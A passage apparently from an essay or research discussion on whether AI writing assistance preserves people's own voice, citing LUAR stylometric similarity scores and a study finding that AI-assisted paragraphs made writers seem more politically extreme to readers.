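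LUAR's sensitivity to mistakes strengthens this reply, because people who want to sound like themselves may not want to keep their typos. One participant, who never put spaces after commas when writing alone, added a few lines to a draft, again omitting those spaces and misspelling "another" as "anotjer". The addition raised the text's similarity to the participant's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. Correcting the errors lowered it to 0.70.

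The comparison may also exaggerate the gap because the unassisted texts came from different tasks, and the way someone writes an apology may not predict how they would write wedding vows.

However, people's judgments of a text can conflict with their other wishes. Röttger and colleagues asked their writers which effects of AI assistance they would accept. Most did not want to seem more politically extreme, but readers who didn't know about the AI rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale based on the AI-assisted paragraphs. The writers had been free to edit those paragraphs, and the comparison left out cases where they preferred their own.

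In a follow-up, warning people that AI tends to have this effect did not reliably change how often they edited or which version they preferred. In another follow-up, the researchers selected AI paragraphs whose predicted stance was closer to the writer's own. This cut the unwanted effect by more than half, but writers strictly preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected paragraphs also made the writers seem less clear and confident, which probably explains the drop.

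These writers may have knowingly accepted a small distortion in exchange for clearer prose, in which case their approval should count. But the warnings were general, and nobody showed the writers how readers had perceived their own paragraphs. A stronger test would show each writer those ratings and let them edit again. If many then changed paragraphs they had left alone before, their first approval would have been a poor guide to what they wanted.
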